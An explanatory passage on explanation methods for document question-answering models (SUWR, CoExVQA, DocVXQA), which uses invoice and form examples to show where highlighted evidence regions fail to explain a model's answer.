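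Their own method, SUWR, meets the condition by uncovering the input in rounds. It decides what to uncover next, or whether to stop, using only the parts already visible, and it never covers a part again. On an invoice, it might always start at the lower right. If it found a deposit there, it could uncover the area above, and then the top of the page. The final selection would contain everything that had guided the search, including the note about paying in euros. It would also contain places where the search found nothing useful, so the highlighted area could be much larger than the evidence.

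### Whether the region explains the answer

Even without a leak, the reader may not use the region it receives. In an example from Indrehus and colleagues, CoExVQA was asked for the total of a bill, chose a region with no readable text, and answered $1,000.00. The correct answer was 262.05. With nothing to read in the box, the model presumably guessed a plausible total. A reviewer would notice an empty box, but a guess that happened to match a figure in the box would look well supported. Changing that figure and asking again would expose the guess.

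The selected region also explains only the answer the model computed from it. DocVXQA might show only the total line where an ordinary Pix2Struct model would use the "Amount due" box. A firm that runs the ordinary model for its higher accuracy therefore can't use DocVXQA's masks to explain that model's answers.

The same limit applies to DocVXQA's own answers from complete pages. One of its test questions asked for the delivery point on a form, and the correct answer was "phipps bend". DocVXQA answered "miops Reid" from the whole page and "shipping pound" from the masked page. The mask shows which part of the form was available for the second answer, but the whole page was available for the first.
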